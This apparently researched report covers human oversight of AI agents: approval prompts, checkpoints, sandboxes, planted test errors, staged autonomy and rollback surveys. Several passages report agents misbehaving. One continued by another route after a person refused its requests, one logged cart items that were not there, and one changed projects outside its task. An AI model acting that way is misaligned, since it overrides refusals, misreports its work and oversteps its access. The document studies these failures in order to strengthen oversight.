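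The group that faced all 18 prompts did best, so fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. Concentrating the prompts on actions that mattered didn't help either. Seven of the ten prompts in the automated-review group concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group that faced them all, yet the automated-review group approved slightly more of it. The experiment shows that cutting prompts isn't enough if people still approve the harmful actions they are shown. It doesn't show that fatigue is harmless, because 18 prompts are probably too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50.

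It is unclear why the rule-writers approved more. The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", so that only more willing participants saw the prompts. That can't fully explain it, because the rule-writers blocked less even counting those automatic refusals. Writing rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment didn't test this. The rule-writers reported having about as much control as the other groups did.

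People easily mistake feeling in control for being in control. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with agents, measures three things separately: how thorough people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect the researchers had planted. A firm that surveys its clerks about a new approval screen learns only how thorough they think they were.

Yan's results have several limits. Participants weren't risking their own money or messages. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar in the original sample. The three designs differed in several ways at once. Overreach also isn't always harmful, since some participants may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call. With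 that call excluded, rule-writers still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% in the group that approved every action and 40% in the automated-review group.

### Prompts that show consequences

The most direct evidence for any remedy comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, who tested whether better prompts lead people to refuse harmful actions. Eighty volunteers each judged six legitimate and six harmful requests using one of four versions of an approval screen, with 20 people per version.

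| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

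In the auditor example, the last version states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The user's instruction to send only totals appears above that statement, along with links to the supporting steps. The facts come from software that records the agent's actions, not from the agent's description.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the information. Organizing it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two versions.

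Half the requests in this study were harmful, far more than a clerk would normally see, so a more detailed prompt would be less cost-effective in normal use. The fullest screen took about 17 seconds longer than the short description and led people to stop 31 more of every 100 harmful requests. At $30 an hour, each additional harmful request stopped would cost about $91 of a clerk's time if one request in 200 is harmful. That falls to about $9 if software has already screened out most of the harmless requests and one in 20 is harmful. The retailer should therefore reduce the number of prompts and improve the ones that remain.

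Showing people more detail about the agent's process can also mislead them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These results are another reason to show the clerk the order itself.

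Prompts could also show whether and how the user can undo an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend this, and practitioners told them that they consider reversibility. Yan suggests that reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels, with an undo option afterwards. Neither study tested these ideas. A countdown would also do little for an unattended refund agent, because nobody would be watching.

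A refusal can be as ambiguous as an approval. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with those refusals. If a clerk rejects a refund because the claim looks fraudulent, the agent shouldn't send a free replacement jacket instead. The screen could let the clerk choose between refusing only the refund and refusing the whole claim.

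### Checkpoints within a task

An agent can stop for a check at a few chosen points instead of asking about every action or waiting until the end. Suppose a task has ten steps of two minutes each and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If a person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 10, which takes 18 minutes. A check after step 5 reduces this to steps 2 to 5, or eight minutes. If the mistake is in step 9, the check after step 5 saves no time, because the agent has to redo steps 9 and 10 either way.

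*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing these points. It takes the success rate of each step and the time needed to check work, find an error and redo the steps after it, then picks the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. In one five-step example, it placed checks close together among the less reliable early steps and none between the last two.

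One study compared checkpoints during a task with a single check at the end, using 48 participants and simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check was also quicker because people had fewer steps to think about.

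The experiment shows that checkpoints save time, but it doesn't show that they stop harmful actions. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to stay alert. The simulated agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The retailer should place a check before any action that can't be undone, wherever that falls in the schedule.

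### Approving a plan

A plan covers many actions in a single request, and the user can still change direction easily. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans more than with individual commands. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers said they put much of their effort into the plan. Some said a good enough plan let agents work for days without interruption, and that writing it helped them understand the design.

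*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Many of the developers' strategies replaced full review with a shortcut, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, say that developers also treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. But an agent can depart from a sound plan or carry it out badly.

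Experimental evidence is limited. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as currency transactions before the agent carried it out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarize the finding as involvement in planning not leading to appropriate trust. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old by then, so any effect may be larger or smaller with newer models. The retailer could have a manager approve a plan to refund everyone who bought a faulty batch of jackets, then have software check each payment against the list of buyers. The manager's approval settles who should get a refund, but the agent could still enter a wrong amount afterward.

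### Confined environments that need fewer prompts

A firm can also reduce how often harmful requests reach people. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them.

An agent can work without asking in a confined environment, such as a copy of the firm's files with no connection to live systems, and needs permission only to affect something outside it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. These answers show what makes people comfortable, not how much harm confinement prevents. But confinement, unlike a permission prompt, works just as well when nobody is paying attention.

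The boundary has to match the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Boundaries also tend to widen. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" extends the agent's permissions, and that products offer no systematic way to reduce them again. Among Claude Code's users, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. The retailer should therefore set the boundary centrally and make clerks' permissions expire.

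Many commercial products make a middle course difficult. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. Confinement can't cover every action. The refund agent can prepare and test payments in a copy of the system, but it has to issue real refunds outside that copy.

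### Planted test cases for reviewers

The retailer can't tell from any of these measures whether its own clerks are stopping harmful requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking this by planting known errors among the real requests, much as Anthropic did in its trial. If clerks miss the planted errors, the retailer can give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. The proposal comes from a position paper, which didn't test whether planting errors improves detection.

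Suppose clerks handle 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. They would see a real harmful request about once a week, too rarely to measure how often they catch them. Adding four planted requests a day gives the retailer 20 results a week. If clerks stop 12 of the 20, their true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so one week's results can't fairly rank individual clerks. Two months of pooled results would give a useful estimate for the team. The planted requests should resemble real ones, and software must intercept them, as with errors planted in drafts.

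Review times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If clerks approve requests faster while approving the same share, they may have stopped reading or become more skilled, and planted cases can help show which. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge individual performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A clerk who expects a penalty for missing planted errors may reject anything unusual, so the retailer should also track how many legitimate refunds clerks turn down.

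## Deciding when to widen or withdraw an agent's freedom

If a retailer knows how often its agent makes mistakes and how many of them its clerks catch, it can use those figures to decide how much the agent may do alone. Under several recent schemes, the firm widens the agent's freedom in stages and takes some of it back when results get worse.

### Promotion in stages

In shadow mode, the agent handles real requests alongside the clerks, but none of its decisions take effect. If it does well, it starts preparing drafts for clerks to release. It then acts alone on low-risk cases while clerks check a random sample. Later, it acts alone on a wider range of cases.

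| Stage | What to measure | When to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Disagreements with clerks, and who was right | Nothing to withdraw, but narrow the task if errors persist |
| Drafting | Errors clerks correct, planted errors they catch, total time per request | Errors rise, or clerks miss too many planted ones |
| Acting on low-risk cases | Errors in the random sample, complaints, reversed refunds | One serious error, or too many errors in the sample |
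| Acting more widely | The same figures for each kind of request | The same, or a change in the model, tools, policy or mix of cases |

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists further evidence to collect before promoting an agent, including how often it declines to answer and whether its performance holds up across shifts and teams. It sets no pass marks because these depend on the business. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, advises most firms to begin with agents that only retrieve information or prepare actions for approval.

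Shadow mode can expose problems that a demonstration hides. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) mentions missing data, fragile connections between systems and correction work that employees do without anyone noticing. Shadow mode also tests the clerks. Suppose the agent and a clerk disagree on 80 of 1,000 requests, and a senior employee finds the agent wrong on 50, the clerk wrong on 20, and either answer acceptable on ten. The retailer then has some idea of its staff's error rate, which it needs to decide who should handle the riskiest work. The senior employee should also check some requests on which the two agreed, since both may have misread the same clause. Shadow mode can't show how customers react to the agent's messages, because customers never receive them.

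The retailer can promote the agent one skill at a time. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), each skill has its own level of autonomy, so an agent could refund unworn returns on its own while still drafting decisions on torn jackets. Each promotion requires evidence of competence in that skill and a recorded authorization from a person. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) recommends measuring wrong content and wrong actions separately once an agent can make changes. A refund agent, for example, could write an accurate reply but pay the wrong amount.

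### Stepping back faster than moving up

Demotion should be easier than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the permitted error rate, or when the team no longer has time to check the work. Any team member can trigger it without approval. The cycle counts do not come from experiments.

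The costs explain the difference. If clerks take 750 requests a week back from the agent, their time costs about $2,250. If the agent is misreading a clause and pays 20 undeserved $60 refunds a day, leaving it alone for a week costs $8,400.

But a trigger that is too sensitive will keep demoting a good agent. Suppose the retailer tolerates a 1% error rate, checks 100 random refunds a week, and demotes the agent whenever it finds two or more errors. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would fail in about 26% of weeks. Requiring two bad weeks in a row lowers its chance of demotion to about 7% for any given pair of weeks. An agent whose error rate has risen to 5% would still fail both weeks 93% of the time, but the retailer would have an extra week of errors before demoting it. A single serious error should therefore trigger immediate demotion, while demotion for small errors can wait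 until a second bad week.

Some failures affect everything the agent does. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an agent system that runs computer networks and has a circuit breaker for such failures. If the failure rate across all categories spikes, the whole system goes back to suggesting actions for people to carry out.

None of this works unless people can take over the agent's work. At six minutes each, 750 requests a week take 75 hours, or about two full-time clerks. A retailer that has reassigned those clerks, or let them forget the refund policy, can't handle those requests if it switches the agent off.

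### How much evidence a promotion needs

If an agent has an error rate of p and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for reasonably large n the limit is

p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent handles 300 cases without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1%, which is three divided by the number of cases. An agent with a 1% error rate would get through 300 cases without an error only about one time in 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications or who had not yet had a disaster with it themselves.

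A few errors don't have to end the trial, but they raise the number of cases needed.

| Errors found | Upper limit after 300 cases | Cases needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 775 |

The retailer should plan for some errors, because good agents often fail a test that allows none. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error.

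The opposite danger is to restart the count after every error until the agent handles 300 cases in a row correctly. An agent with a 1% error rate would reach 300 after about 1,940 cases on average, which is less than two weeks' work at 1,000 requests a week. An agent with a 2% error rate would take about 21 weeks. The retailer has to fix the number of cases in advance. It also has to count the errors from earlier attempts unless it has changed the agent to correct them.

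The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any error. If clerks find only about a third of errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation did, 300 apparently clean cases support an error-rate limit of 3% rather than 1%, and the retailer would need 900 to support the lower limit.

### What a clean record leaves open

A limit of 1% is useful for errors that cost $60 but almost useless for very expensive ones. Suppose the agent might email one customer's records to another, at a cost of $50,000 per error. After 300 clean cases, the expected loss could still be as high as $500 per request. To support a limit of one in 10,000, clerks would have to check 30,000 cases and find no errors. At 1.75 minutes per case, this would take 875 hours and cost about $26,000. The expected loss could still be $5 per request, more than the $3 of clerk's time that the agent saves. The retailer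 should instead prevent the error by blocking the agent's access to other customers' records.

Similar cases provide less evidence about an agent's reliability than the same number of varied cases. If 200 of the 300 refunds were for the same faulty jacket, those 200 mostly test whether the agent can handle that one kind of refund.

The cases also have to resemble future ones. Suppose only 15 of the 300 involved damaged goods. Fifteen clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 18% on those requests. If a bad delivery then makes damaged goods half of all requests, the overall error rate could be around 9%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

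### Retesting after a change

The agent does change, sometimes without the retailer's involvement. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) argues that an agent has no stable final state, partly because the supplier may update the model it runs on. After an update, the 300 clean cases from the old model give some reason to expect the new one to do well, but they can't count towards the new model's 3/n limit.

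The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that firms decide beforehand which changes will lead to a review. It suggests a review after model updates, altered tools, a new business context, worse performance or new legal requirements. It allows a lighter review for small changes to the agent's instructions and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. But even a small edit is worth testing, since many models did much worse with reworded instructions.

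The easiest test is to replay saved requests with known answers. Suppose the old model got 20 of 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong, but seven of those 12 are requests that the old model handled correctly. A clerk should read those seven before anyone approves the change, since they may cost the company more than the 15 errors that disappeared. Replay can't show how the customer would have answered the new model's questions, because the saved conversation contains only replies to the old one.

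After replay, the retailer can give the new model a small share of live requests, which engineers call a canary release. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, recommends both steps. It also recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if unsupported actions increase or if the monitoring data covers different things than before. In the second case, the firm can no longer tell whether the agent is working as well as it did.

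### Singapore's guidance on human checkpoints

Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible actions such as payments and outgoing messages, and for unusual behavior. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action.

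Taken literally, this would require a clerk to approve every refund and every reply, and the clerks' attention would slip. IMDA itself warns about this, and accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. One arrangement it describes requires approval only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. The retailer could adopt that arrangement by requiring approval only for refunds above $50.

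IMDA also advises firms to track how often people reject or modify the agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without reading them. Firms can plant errors to help find out whether this is happening.

The framework includes an official example of gradual rollout. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced two programming agents in October 2025. At first only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, while GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to connect those tools. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to other government agencies and then to contractors. GovTech also relaxed one control after the first phase by letting the agents run some commands in a sandbox without approval. The case shows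 how to order the stages, but it gives no error rates from before or after.

Before-and-after figures from companies are rare. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, reports that an agent at a large financial institution in Hong Kong now fills in security questionnaires in 15 minutes, a task that typically took more than 100 hours of staff time. The figure is the company's own and measures speed rather than accuracy. These questionnaires usually contain hundreds of questions. If a person spent one minute checking each of 300 answers, the whole task would take over five hours, which is still a large saving but 21 times the reported time.

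Narrow agents should make such comparisons easier. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) points out that a tool built into one workflow can be judged by whether it reduces handling time, improves accuracy or clears a backlog. The benefits of a general assistant are spread across many small tasks and are harder to find in the accounts.

### What firms say about unreviewed changes

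Surveys give a broader but less reliable picture. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked firms in July and August 2026 whether they let automated tests alone approve changes to live systems. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among firms that deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year fell from 75% to 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

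The 19-point fall in one month is uncertain because the two surveys reached separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. August had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms with agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the fall, since the share also dropped among respondents with that authority, from 88% to 61%.

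Other results suggest the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools apparently jumped from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is very fast for companies to adopt software. In an earlier wave, reposted by Machine Learning Times, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes was two-thirds, so the share rose before it fell. The fall may show growing caution, but two or three such surveys can't establish a trend.

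The August survey also found that 61% of firms that test before release had seen an AI system pass and then fail with customers in the past year, compared with half in the earlier wave. A firm counts towards the 61% after one failure, however many faulty systems its tests stopped, so the figure isn't a failure rate for tests. It does show that passing an internal test is often not enough to justify skipping the later stages.

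The wording of a survey question can affect the results more than the month in which it is asked. The headline figure in *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), from Caylent, which sells cloud services for running agents, counts everyone who could name some condition under which agents might change live systems alone. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* describes a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives, in which only 10% said that their firms let agents make decisions across several business functions without human approval. A leader of a cautious firm could be counted in Caylent's 98% and also among the other 90% in the Tata survey.

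### Why a rollback can be a good sign

Sinch, which sells communications software, commissioned a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries (Carey, 2026, *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*). *Production is where the real story starts* (Sinch, 2026) reports that 74% of firms with a live customer communications agent had rolled one back or shut one down because of a governance failure. The most common reason was a leak of personal data (31%), followed by invented answers or brand damage (21%) and the lack of a record of what the agent had done (17%).

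The 75% figure is the share of firms that had ever rolled back an agent. A firm with ten agents would have a 75% chance of at least one rollback if each agent had an independent 13% chance. The figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of agents fail, or that the firms gave up on them.

Among firms that described their safeguards as fully mature, the share was higher, at 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which finds failures that other firms miss. For example, a retailer that notices 30 wrong refunds and pauses its agent for a day has had a rollback, while one that pays wrong refunds for a year without noticing has not. But the survey didn't test this explanation. Firms with mature safeguards may have run more agents for longer, or built the safeguards after an earlier failure. Separating these possibilities would require asking firms how long each fault lasted and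 how many customers it affected.

Sinch also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells communications infrastructure. In ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, Sinch's product chief says engineers spend most of their time on safety systems, many of which their communications infrastructure should provide. The 74% may still be right, but a buyer should be wary of the conclusion that firms need a better supplier.

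Ninety percent of respondents felt at least somewhat confident that they were ready to deploy such agents at scale. Of those, 75% had already had a rollback, compared with 74% of all firms with live agents, so a manager's confidence is not a good reason to skip a stage.

### How long limits are worth building

Some people expect most of these limits to become unnecessary soon. METR's time horizon doubled about five times between March 2025 and November 2026, though on different tasks. Some firms already plan to loosen controls. Stability Solutions, a data company described in IMDA's framework, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, and expects to stop as the agent improves.

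The case for lasting limits starts from the slower gains in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured up to mid-2026. A refund takes a clerk six minutes, far less than the latest horizon, yet agents still get some refunds wrong. The fact that agents can do longer tasks therefore doesn't show how quickly the remaining errors on short tasks will disappear.

For limits that prevent ordinary errors, the disagreement comes down to that speed. If a limit saves S dollars a week at first, and a better agent halves the saving every h weeks, the total saving is

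S × h / ln 2

Suppose the limit costs $30,000 to build and saves $500 a week at first. If errors halve every six months, the limit saves about $19,000 in all and isn't worth building. If they halve every two years, it saves about $75,000. The limit pays for itself only if errors take more than about 42 weeks to halve. The retailer can estimate how fast errors are falling by replaying the same saved requests with each new model. It should also consider whether it plans to give the agent harder work, because the agent may then keep making errors that the limit prevents.

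The other argument for lasting limits is that somebody has to be accountable for the result. Alenezi argues that agents can do the work but take no responsibility for it, so the people who deploy them remain accountable. Randall Hunt of Caylent says the open question is now "authority, not accuracy". Even a perfectly accurate agent would need somebody to decide how much it may spend.

But accountability doesn't require a person to approve every action. A manager who is accountable for the refunds clerks pay doesn't read each one, but relies on spending limits, records and spot checks. The accountability argument therefore supports keeping a named owner, a complete log and the ability to stop the agent, rather than a permanent approval gate. Most executives seem to expect a similar arrangement. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most agents to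 be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. This is a forecast by people who are buying agents, and it doesn't show that the agents will be ready.

### What survives a new model

Firms can invest before the dispute is settled, because some investments keep their value either way. Research that followed firms through a change of model would best show which ones. Without it, a firm can ask whether each investment depends on the work itself or on a particular model's weaknesses.

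The retailer can use its saved requests and their correct answers to test any model, because they depend on the work rather than the model. Staff still have to add new kinds of request and revise the answers when the refund policy changes. Logs, payment caps and the ability to hold or reverse a payment also work with any model. A cap against rare, expensive errors is especially worth keeping, since the retailer can't collect enough cases to show that those errors have stopped.

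Fixed workflows are more likely to become a burden. Suppose the retailer fixed the order of steps because an early agent sometimes paid before confirming who the customer was. If a newer agent never makes this mistake, the sequence only makes it less flexible. The retailer can test this by replaying saved requests with and without the sequence, then loosening it for a small share of live requests. It should keep the rule that blocks payment before an identity check, because that rule adds almost no overhead and doesn't dictate the order of the other steps.

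Instructions written around an old model's habits may also do harm when a new model replaces it. Confidence cut-offs need to be measured again, because a 35% threshold that separated good refunds from bad ones for the old model may not work for the new one.

Few firms seem ready for a change of AI supplier. In the Tata survey that Sostav describes, 90% of executives said the ability to use different models and suppliers mattered to their investment decisions, but only 7% of firms had company-wide plans to keep work going during such a change. The retailer can prepare by storing its test cases and logs outside its supplier's platform and replaying the cases on a rival's model before it needs one.
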